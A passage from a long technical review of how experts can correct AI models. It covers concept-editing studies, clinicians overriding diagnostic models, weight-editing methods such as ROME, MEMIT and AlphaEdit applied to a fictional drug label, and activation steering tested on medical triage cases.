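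One group of participants got no help. The others saw the model's answer alone, its answer with six fixed concepts, or its answer with six concepts they could switch on and off. Participants who saw the model's answer could always give a different one, but those who saw only the answer could not correct the model's concepts.

| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
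|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People who could edit the concepts scored at most about a point higher than people who could only see them. The differences among the three groups with help were not statistically significant in either study. For sparrows, though, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help. Fixed concepts also helped people catch the model's mistakes about emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer.

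About a third of the people who could edit concepts never changed one. Without them, the sparrow group's accuracy rises to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone (p = .049). But the groups may then no longer be comparable, despite random assignment, because people who edit concepts may also look more carefully at the bird. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. This is only weak evidence that diligence isn't the whole explanation, because looking harder may help more with a bird's chest than with the tone of an email. The sparrow study also excluded 38% of its participants, mostly people without help who had failed attention checks.

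People did use the controls sensibly, changing 33% of the sparrow concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. For the vaguer email concepts, they changed 22% and 9%. Bogani and colleagues conclude that correcting concepts is most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer but can easily judge the concepts. But many dermatologists can often diagnose a lesion more reliably than they can label its parts. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* reports that agreement among experts on the features of pigmented lesions varied and was sometimes low. They agreed most about vessels and network structures and least about dots and globules.

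### Why people like models they can adjust

Controls can be useful even if nobody makes good corrections with them, because people are more willing to use a model they can change. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to forecast how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When they could not change its forecasts, 32% chose to use the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points.

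The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by 10 points, 71% with 5 points and 68% with 2. On average, people used about half or two thirds of the adjustment they were allowed. Forecasts improved because more people used the model, whose forecasts were better than their own. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people often make such forecasts worse by adjusting them.

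Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with 280 people and a generalized additive model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Letting people adjust the model raised the share who chose it from 51.1% to 73.9%. Showing them its curves made little difference (63.9% compared with 60.2%). People who saw every prediction and could change it freely were off by 100 bicycles on average, while the model alone was off by about 80. Still, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions, so some adjustments may have helped.

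Control over how a model is built has a less consistent effect. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) found that people became more willing to use a model when they could choose its training algorithm, but not when they could change its inputs. The study only partly reproduced the earlier finding about adjustable predictions.

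None of these experiments tested clinicians. If the same thing happens in hospitals, doctors may accept a model more readily because it has sliders, whether or not the sliders do anything useful. Whether that helps or harms patients would depend on whether the model is more accurate than the doctors. In the skin study, the clinicians were right 78% of the time and the model 70%, so following it more often could easily have lowered their accuracy.

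### Clinicians who can only override

Recent clinical studies mostly let doctors accept or reject an answer. In the ear study by Yi and colleagues, otology professors were the most accurate group working alone, at 78.7%. With the model's suggestions they reached 89.7%, less than the senior residents (93.8%) and the model alone (95%). When a suggestion contradicted their earlier diagnosis, the professors adopted it 66% of the time and the senior residents 84%. There were only three professors, but their results show how overriding a good model can limit how much it improves accuracy.

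*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports a similar loss. In its video trial on Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI guidance in about 16% of decisions. Doctors also differ in how often they override AI. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), one radiologist accepted 41% of the suggested text, while two others accepted 66% and 68%.

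Concepts might have helped the professors see why the model's answers differed from theirs, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned clinicians either to correct concepts or only to override answers.

### When a correction beats an override

Without such a study, a small calculation can still show what the result would depend on. Skirzyński and colleagues define the benefit of corrections as the model's accuracy after them minus its accuracy before. But an expert who could write down her own diagnosis instead needs to compare the corrected model's accuracy with her own.

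Take a case with two possible diagnoses that depends on one concept. Let q be the chance that the expert judges the concept correctly, and m the chance that the model's answer is right once the concept has its true value. If she gets the concept wrong, the model gives the opposite answer, which is right with probability 1 − m. Assuming that her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the accuracy after a correction is

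q · m + (1 − q)(1 − m)

A correction beats an override when this is greater than d, the chance that her own diagnosis is right. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | q | m | Accuracy after correction | Accuracy after override (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior doctor, clear concept | 90% | 85% | 78% | 65% |
| Junior doctor, vague concept | 70% | 85% | 64% | 65% |
| Specialist, clear concept | 95% | 85% | 81.5% | 90% |
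| Specialist, better model | 95% | 97% | 92% | 90% |

Correcting the concept helps the junior doctor because she can recognise an ulcer but doesn't know how much weight to give it. There is old evidence that models are good at this weighing. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) summarises research in which properly fitted linear models predicted numerical outcomes from numerical evidence better than clinicians' intuition did. The specialist already weighs the evidence well, so correcting the concept helps her only if the model weighs it even better.

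For SkinCon, m may be too low. The model Shin and colleagues tested on it was wrong about 29% of the time even with every concept correct, so m was about 71%. A clinician who judged every concept correctly and relied on that model would therefore be right less often than Furby's clinicians, whose own final diagnoses were right 78% of the time. This comparison is rough because the models and images differed, but a low m would explain why better concepts improved the diagnosis so little.

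The formula also assumes that correcting the concept will change the answer. Suppose the dermatologist's model classifies any lesion with a risk above 50% as melanoma. Correcting "ulcerated" changes the diagnosis, but setting "bleeding" to 0 instead lowers the risk only from 70% to 56%, so the diagnosis stays the same however certain she is. If a diagnosis depends on three concepts and an expert is right about each 90% of the time, she gets all three right in only 73% of cases, assuming her errors are independent.

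Correcting the model's concepts takes longer than overriding its answer. Suppose the junior doctor reviews only doubtful cases, in which the model alone is right half the time. An override takes her 30 seconds and raises accuracy from 50% to 65%. A correction takes a minute and raises it to 78%. In an hour she could override 120 cases and gain 18 right answers, or correct 60 cases and gain about 17. Overriding is therefore slightly better if she always has more doubtful cases to review. If there are only 60, correcting them gains about 17 right answers in an hour, while overriding them gains 9 in half an hour.

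An expert can correct a concept, look at the model's new answer and still reject it. Combining the two methods is better than using either alone only if she can tell which of the two answers to trust, and the professors in the ear study often couldn't.

### When the expert already knows the answer

If the dermatologist is certain, and right, that a mole is harmless, d is 100% and no correction can improve her diagnosis. She could correct "ulcerated" and see the predicted risk fall, but she would spend extra time reaching the same diagnosis. If the model still predicted melanoma, she would also have to override it.

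Correcting concepts may still help later patients. A developer who sees fifty overrides learns that the model is often wrong about harmless moles, but not why. If the dermatologist has instead corrected "ulcerated" from yes to no fifty times, always on moles with crusts, the developer can see which part of the model needs fixing. If correcting a concept makes the model's answer right, the model had probably misread that concept. If the answer stays wrong with every concept corrected, either the weights are wrong or the list of concepts lacks something the dermatologist can see.

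Checking the concepts can also expose a doctor's own mistake. If she looks for the concept that misled the model and finds that all of them are right, she has a reason to look at the mole again before she overrules the model. These benefits are plausible, but neither Furby and colleagues nor Bogani and colleagues measured them. The benefit to later patients would depend on the hospital storing the corrections and someone reading them.

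## Can a wrong medical or scientific fact be corrected in a language model's weights?

Large language models usually have no list of named concepts for a doctor to correct. Weight editing tries to change one fact stored among a model's billions of weights without changing anything else.

Suppose a model has learned that doctors must not give zelafen, a fictional painkiller, to patients with liver failure. New trials find the drug safe for these patients but harmful to people with kidney failure, so the regulator changes the contraindication (the condition that rules out a drug). A pharmacist wants the model to complete "Doctors must not give zelafen to patients with" with "kidney failure". She also expects it to warn against zelafen for a patient on dialysis, apply the new rule to the drug's brand name, and state the same dose as before.

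### One layer as a lookup table

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which dozens of layers update in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a fact enters this process. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens of the name "The Space Needle", which usually makes the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one token's recorded activations at one layer, to see whether the model 
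again predicts "Seattle". They tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the last token of the name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, mostly through the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat one weight matrix W in a middle feed-forward part as a lookup table. The input is a key k that stands for the subject, and the output is a value v = Wk that carries facts about it. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), first computes a key k\* for zelafen by averaging the drug's activations over 50 short random texts that end with its name. Next it searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "kidney failure", while keeping what the model predicts after "zelafen is a" roughly the same. Then it changes W so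 that k\* retrieves v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Ŵ is the edited matrix, and v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the wanted value and the current one. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so C reflects which keys are common. The symbol ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ means the inverse of a matrix. The change is called "rank one" because it is a column multiplied by a row. It changes the values retrieved by the sampled keys less, in squared error, than any other change that makes k\* retrieve v\* exactly.

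Suppose each key and value has only two numbers. The first number of a value stands for "liver failure" and the second for "kidney failure", and the model names whichever is larger. W has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the model answers "liver failure" for all three drugs in the table. Zelafen's key is (1, 0), which currently retrieves the value (1, 0). The pharmacist wants it to retrieve (0, 1), so the gap is (−1, 1).

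| Drug | Key | Value before | After an edit that ignores C | After ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelafen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Common related drug | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.21, 0.19) |
| Rare drug | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2.02, −1.02) |

If the edit ignores C, the related drug's value also changes to "kidney failure", because its key resembles zelafen's. The last column assumes that the sample contains the related drug's key nine times and the other two keys once each. ROME then barely changes the related drug's value, but it moves the rare drug's value far from the original. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room to avoid such collisions. Even so, the formula best protects whatever Wikipedia mentions often, and it may protect a hospital's rarer drugs the least.

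### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers usually test an edit for efficacy, generalization and specificity. Efficacy means the edit works on the sentence used to make it. Generalization means it also works on rephrasings, such as "Who should avoid zelafen?" Specificity, also called locality, means unrelated facts stay the same, including similar facts about other drugs. A fourth test, which many studies leave out, checks whether the edit carries over to its implications, such as the patient on dialysis.

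To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 facts, each paired with a false replacement, such as the Louvre being in Rome instead of Paris. False replacements make it easier to tell whether an edit worked, because the model is unlikely to give those answers otherwise. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL, with one edit at a time.

| Method | Edited sentence | Rephrased | Neighbouring facts |
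|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME is the only method here that scores well in all three columns. But the test is lenient, because an edit counts as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would output neither. Choosing between the two answers at random would score 50%.

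ROME also edits a fact in only one direction. After adding "zelafen is ruled out by kidney failure", the pharmacist would need a second edit for "kidney failure rules out zelafen". She also has to express her correction as a subject, a relation and an object, and "halve the dose if kidney function falls below a certain level" doesn't fit that form easily. Meng and colleagues did not test numerical or logical knowledge.

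### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

The argument for ROME was that causal tracing finds where the model stores a fact, so an edit should go there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by tracing each fact and then editing it at several layers. If the argument were right, edits would work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact.

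Hase and colleagues found that the correlation between tracing results and editing success was close to zero at most layers. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default in GPT-J, it was −0.13, meaning that stronger tracing results went with slightly less successful edits. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and its successors normally edit, but ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the editing task. Tracing predicted success in one of them, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

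One explanation is that ROME adds a new answer that overrides the old one without removing it. If so, it differs from deleting the asthma term in the pneumonia model, where the researchers changed the number that produced the effect. If the old contraindication is still in the weights, the model could return to it when a question is asked in a different way.

### The patient on dialysis

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested how editing one fact affects related facts. Their examples come from general knowledge, such as the siblings of the musician Prince, but each of their six tests has a counterpart for zelafen.

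| What the test checks | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Which painkillers does kidney failure rule out? | A list that includes zelafen |
| Combination with a fact about the new answer | May a patient on dialysis for kidney failure take zelafen? | No |
| Combination with a fact about something else | Who must avoid the flu tablet that contains zelafen? | Patients with kidney failure |
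| Other names | Who must avoid the drug under its brand name? | Patients with kidney failure |
| Other answers to the same question | What else rules out zelafen? | Pregnancy, as before |
| Other facts about the subject | What is the adult dose? | The same as before |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the edited sentence, and only questions for which the model already had the necessary facts right. ROME, MEMIT (a successor described below) and a third method still averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the set of facts. Accuracy was at least 87% in every setting for other names, but with ROME on GPT-2 XL it was only 27% for logical consequences and about 38% for each kind of combination.

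The result for other facts about the edited subject is more worrying. GPT-2 XL answered all of these questions correctly before the edit, but only 38% of them after ROME edited it. ROME had barely affected neighbouring facts on CounterFact, but those facts are about other subjects. Changing a contraindication for zelafen might therefore leave the model's answers about ibuprofen alone and still corrupt its answer about zelafen's dose, which a pharmacist would probably not think to check.

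Logical consequences were especially hard to get right for popular subjects. After edits with ROME, GPT-J got 54% of them right for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. A well-known subject has more related facts that need to change, so common drugs may be harder to edit correctly than obscure ones. *ChainEdit* (2025), which tries to spread an edit along logical rules, still calls logical generalization the most challenging kind.

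### Thousands of edits

Regulators change many drug labels, so a hospital would need more than one edit. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to large batches. Their method, MEMIT, adds this change to a layer's matrix W:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts to be edited. R holds the difference between the desired and current value for each fact. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary text, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly the edit preserves existing knowledge. ROME stores its one new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT allows small errors in the new facts to reduce errors in the old ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J.

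After 10,000 CounterFact edits in a single batch, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of edited sentences and 88.6% of rephrasings. Its score on neighbouring facts fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left all three scores at about 50%, no better than chance.

New drug warnings arrive over months rather than in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied up to 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J one at a time. Scores on neighbouring facts declined steadily, and the model lost facts from earlier edits, although ROME lost almost three times as many. The damage built up slowly before the model failed.

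Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this by allowing changes only in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. Let K₀ hold the keys of facts to protect, which they estimate from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They compute a projection matrix P that removes from any change the part that would affect those keys, so that ΔPK₀ = 0 and every protected key still retrieves its old value. With K_p for the keys of earlier edits and I for the identity matrix, the change is

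Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The K_p term discourages changes to earlier edits, and I keeps the change small.

In the two-number example, suppose AlphaEdit protects only the common related drug. Ignoring the term that keeps changes small, the related drug stays at exactly (1.4, 0) and zelafen moves to (0, 1), but the rare drug ends up at (2.33, −1.33), even further out than with ROME. If AlphaEdit also protects the rare drug, the two protected keys use up both directions and no edit is possible. Large models have far more directions, but few are completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if the sampled keys hardly use it. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers only knowledge whose keys resemble the sampled keys.

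AlphaEdit still did much better than MEMIT. After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of edited sentences with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. On neighbouring facts, AlphaEdit scored 67.9%, above MEMIT's 51.6% but well below the unedited model's 89.5%.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated this experiment with nearly the same scores, then made more edits. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested had dropped to between 48% and 49% on the edited sentences, which is chance level. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had returned to 97.8% and Llama 3 to 69.4%. Nobody has explained this recovery, but another 5,000 edits seem unlikely to repair a ruined model, so a fault in the evaluation may have caused part of the drop. Llama 3's decline on other tasks is harder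 to dismiss. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and it became much worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones after about 5,000.

AlphaEdit also failed on two newer model families, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, with efficacy below 50% after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that these models arrange their layers in ways that break the method's assumptions. Their edited models often wrote incoherent text even when the probability scores were excellent, and the researchers could not tell whether the edits or the published code caused this.

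### Letting the model finish its sentence

A model can score 99% on an editing test and still write nonsense, so the test must be missing something. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the usual way of testing edits with the way researchers normally test question answering. They took everyday questions that a model had answered wrongly, made one edit for each, and asked again. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% accuracy on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), although such methods typically score about 96% in the editing literature. Two methods that store edits in added modules lowered the average, scoring 21.6% and 1.2%. ROME reached 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and a form of fine-tuning 61.1%.

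Two features of the usual tests explain most of the difference. The first is teacher forcing. To check whether the model answers "kidney failure", the test supplies "kidney" before it checks the next word, so a mistake on the first word can't lead to further mistakes. The second is that the test cuts off the answer at the length of the correct one. An edited model could write "kidney failure is safe with zelafen" and pass, because the test scores only the first two words. Yang and colleagues found real cases of this. One model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, began with the target answer "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". When they let Llama 3 end its own answers and changed nothing else, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8%.

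The researchers then made 1,000 edits one after another. ROME and MEMIT kept 0.2% or less of their corrections on all three models. Fine-tuning kept between 23% and 53%, but at most 20% of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. AlphaEdit was not among the six methods tested, so its high scores still come mainly from the lenient kind of test.

### Medical exam questions

Benchmarks made from medical material give even lower scores. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) built theirs from two sets of exam questions, one of them from entrance exams for Indian medical graduates. For each model, they selected questions it got wrong, edited in the right answer, and asked again with the answer options in a different order. They also used another language model to help write new clinical scenarios that depend on the same fact, and off-topic questions that the tested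 model had answered correctly before the edit. The table shows results for single edits to Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on the Indian questions. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning.

| Method | Original question | New scenario | Off-topic questions still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
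| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |

Guessing on these four-option questions scores 25%, so MEMIT's edits hardly helped on new scenarios and ROME's helped only a little. The first row is 0% and 100% only because the researchers chose the questions that way. A small model's answers can change for trivial reasons, so some of the apparent gains and losses would probably have appeared without any real change in what the model had learned.

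Chen and colleagues found that editing a model to give an explanation works better than editing it to give only the answer. They give the model the question, the right answer and a textbook passage, have it write out the reasoning, and use that text as the target of the edit. This improved average scores by 6% to 11%, depending on the model. For zelafen, the target would include why the drug harms people with kidney failure, which might help the model answer the question about the patient on dialysis. Chen and colleagues leave such multi-step questions to future work.

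Successive medical edits damaged models much sooner than the edits in the general benchmarks did. After 50 medical edits with MEMIT, two Llama models scored zero on school mathematics problems and on trivia, and wrote strings of punctuation. With LoRA, accuracy on the medical questions fell almost to zero within 50 to 100 edits. AlphaEdit held up far better, but its damage was concentrated in medicine. After 100 edits, Llama 3.1 had lost 9.5 points on the medical subjects in MMLU and 3.3 on the others. Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) lost 28.3 points on the medical subjects, while its score on the school mathematics problems rose slightly, from 81.9% to 83.6%. A hospital that checked its edited model only on general tests could miss this damage.

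*MedMKEB* (2025) extends such tests to medical models that read images as well as text. It reports that existing editing methods are inadequate and argues that medicine needs specialized ones.

### A current document instead of an edit

The pharmacist could add the new label to the model's prompt instead of changing its weights. In retrieval, software searches a collection of current documents and adds the relevant passage to each request. Cohen and colleagues tested the simplest version, without search, by beginning each question with the new fact in the form "Imagine that …". This outperformed ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and by 29 on the first LLaMA (7 billion).

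The kind of mistake also matters, because a pharmacist who gets no answer about dialysis can look it up, but one who gets a wrong answer may see no reason to. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of LLaMA's failures for each method. When the new fact was in the prompt, 71% were non-answers such as "unknown", and 18% were new errors or unrelated text. With ROME, 45% were non-answers and 34.5% were new errors or unrelated text.

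The medical benchmark contains a similar comparison, although Chen and colleagues did not set it up as one. They kept a question only if the model could answer it correctly when given the reference passage. Showing the model the right passage would therefore have corrected every original question, while most edits corrected fewer than half. This is the best case for retrieval, because a real system has to find the right passage first, and neither study tested that step. If the system missed the right document or retrieved an outdated one, the model would still have the old contraindication.

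Weight editing has a smaller advantage over fine-tuning than the early results suggested. When Yang and colleagues corrected single answers to everyday questions, fine-tuning did slightly better than ROME on two of the three models, but ROME was clearly ahead on Llama 3 (69.1% to 56.0%). LoRA roughly matched AlphaEdit in most of the medical tests of single edits, but AlphaEdit has a clear advantage after dozens of successive edits. For one changed drug label, the evidence favours giving the model a current document, which the pharmacist can also read, date and withdraw.

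All these results come from fairly small models. The largest model edited in these studies was GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, and the 2026 replication of AlphaEdit used models of up to 8 billion. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME handled implications better in larger models, so the scores might improve with size. But in the same study, a much smaller model was competitive with GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) when both had the new fact in the prompt, so size may not be enough.

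Domain experts had little part in this research. Experts verified the edits in *MedMKEB*, three people checked a sample of the explanations that Chen and colleagues' models wrote, and 15 volunteers rated text from models edited with ROME. In none of these studies does a doctor, pharmacist or scientist appear to have chosen a correction for their own work and then used the edited model. An expert using these methods would only have to name the subject and the new answer, and software would compute the change. But she couldn't tell from the changed weights what else they affect, whereas the physicians in Münster could see this from a curve.

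## Can internal features be adjusted to correct a large language model's mistakes?

Steering changes a model's activations only while the steering is switched on, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose a parent writes to a clinic that her son's lips are swelling after his first dose of an antibiotic, and a language model that sorts messages recommends a routine appointment. The model may have made this mistake even though its weights contain no wrong fact about allergies. A physician would want it to respond more strongly to signs of an allergic emergency, and researchers have tried three ways of strengthening such a signal inside a network.

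### Three ways to turn up a signal

One way uses a sparse autoencoder. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so no one activation stands for "allergic reaction". A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations at one point in the model as a sum of features, with only a few active at once. If x is the list of activations for one token,

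x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is the fixed direction of one feature, f is how active that feature is on this token, b is a constant, and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training keeps ε small and penalizes active features. Another language model, or less often a person, then labels each feature based on texts that activate it.

To steer with a feature, an operator sets ("clamps") its activity to a chosen value α. In the procedure used by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, the other features and ε stay as they were, so clamping feature j amounts to

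x′ = x + (α − fⱼ)vⱼ

If the allergy feature has an activity of 0.5 and the physician sets it to 4, the software adds 3.5 times the feature's direction.

Adding a steering direction needs no autoencoder. A researcher collects texts that show a property and texts that don't, averages the model's activations over each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

w = (average with the property) − (average without it), and then x′ = x + αw

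Clamping the feature at 4 has no effect on a message where it is already 4, whereas adding a steering direction shifts the model's activations by the same amount for every message. Neither method distinguishes between patients, so if the setting stays on, a request for a repeat prescription also gets a strong allergy signal.

Guide Labs, an AI company, took another route and built named concepts into a language model from the start. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, is a concept bottleneck model with 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 concepts. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how the model splits its last internal state h before it chooses a word:

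h = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + u + ε

Each k is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a named concept is present, and K is that concept's learned direction. The term u collects concepts that the model found by itself and that have no names, and ε is the remainder. The score of a word y is h · W_y, where W_y is a list of weights for that word. Setting concept c to α, with everything else fixed, therefore changes the word's score by

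(α − k_c) K_c · W_y

Suppose the concept "allergic emergency" is at 0.05, the physician raises it to 0.6, and K_c · W_y is 4 for the word "ambulance". The word's score rises by 0.55 × 4 = 2.2, which makes it about nine times as likely as before, relative to any word the concept doesn't affect. No other method here lets an expert calculate the effect on the next word in advance. The design also loses little accuracy. Guide Labs reports average benchmark results within about 10% of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

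Guide Labs suggested in *Steerling-8B* (2026), when it released the model, that concept control could replace thousands of safety training examples. The evidence at the time was about changing the topic the model writes about. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, steered the model towards 100 concepts, with 20 neutral prompts for each, and had another language model rate the results from 0 to 2. The average score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. It is much easier to check whether a model writes about tenancy law, one of Nguyen's examples, than whether it recognises an emergency.

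### Four methods on 400 triage cases

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes of this kind can correct missed emergencies in 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, 132 with a hazard and 68 without. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. Three physicians judged every case. The hazards ranged from anaphylaxis and overdoses to drug interactions and breaches of privacy.

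Two models wrote a recommendation for each case, and a program searched the recommendations for phrases such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". By this measure, Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards and Qwen 2.5, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, detected 65.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the misses. In Steerling-8B they set the 20 concepts that differed most between detected and missed hazards. In Qwen they trained a sparse autoencoder at the middle layer and clamped the 20 features most associated with hazards. They also added a steering direction at layer 23, which was the average activations for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. They did the same at layer 22 but called it activation patching, so two of the study's four methods are nearly the same.

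| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
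| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling-8B rows cover only the cases written by the physician. Setting the hazard concepts did no better than setting random ones (p = 0.84), and only the strong steering directions corrected clearly more answers than they made wrong.

Basu and colleagues contrast these results with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier they trained on Qwen's activations to separate hazards from benign cases, which reached an AUROC of 98.2%. Qwen's written answers caught only 45.1% of hazards, and they describe the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between the information in the model's activations and its output. They conclude that current methods can't reliably use this internal information to correct the model's answers.

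### Does the model know more than it writes?

The 53-point gap comes from subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC. Only sensitivity depends on the threshold, so a classifier with an AUROC of 98% could catch nearly all hazards or hardly any. A fairer comparison uses AUROC for both. For yes-or-no answers like Qwen's, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Qwen correctly passed 84.4% of benign cases, so its AUROC is (0.451 + 0.844) / 2, or about 0.65, which is 33 points below 0.98.

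Part of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with medicine. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards (91.7%), while 188 of the 256 benign cases (73.4%) were real messages. Imagine a classifier that knows no medicine and calls a case hazardous whenever it looks like a physician wrote it. Its sensitivity would be 0.917 and its specificity 0.734, so its AUROC would be

(0.917 + 0.734) / 2 ≈ 0.83

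A probe could learn this difference easily, because invented cases and real messages probably differ in length, spelling and tone. The results fit this explanation, since the probe already reached 0.96 at the first of Qwen's 28 layers, where the model has done very little with the text, and the best layer added only 0.02. But the probe could also detect real danger that early from words such as "overdose", so the high score doesn't prove that it was using the source. Testing it separately on each source would help settle this, but the study reports no such test.

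The program that scored the answers also made the model look worse than it was. Because the instructions described the user as a care coordinator, the model often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the program's list of phrases. With a better list, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, or 105 of 144 hazards, so the model had recommended action in other words for about 40 of the 79 hazards it was counted as missing. Twenty-one of the physician's hazards concerned privacy, and the list may have been unfair there too, because a good answer might withhold a patient's details and contain none of the emergency phrases.

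Basu and colleagues reply that the same program classified the answers before and after steering, so its mistakes shouldn't bias the comparison. But they computed the steering direction from the cases that the program had sorted into detected and missed. If many answers in the two groups differed only in phrasing, steering could partly just make the model write "call your doctor", which the program would count as a corrected mistake.

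### What the failed corrections show

Steerling-8B was a poor candidate for correction. Nguyen notes that the released version was a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Among the real messages, it flagged 4 of 12 hazards and 62 of 188 benign cases, or 33% of each. Guide Labs derived its concepts from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing, although Basu and colleagues call them medical.

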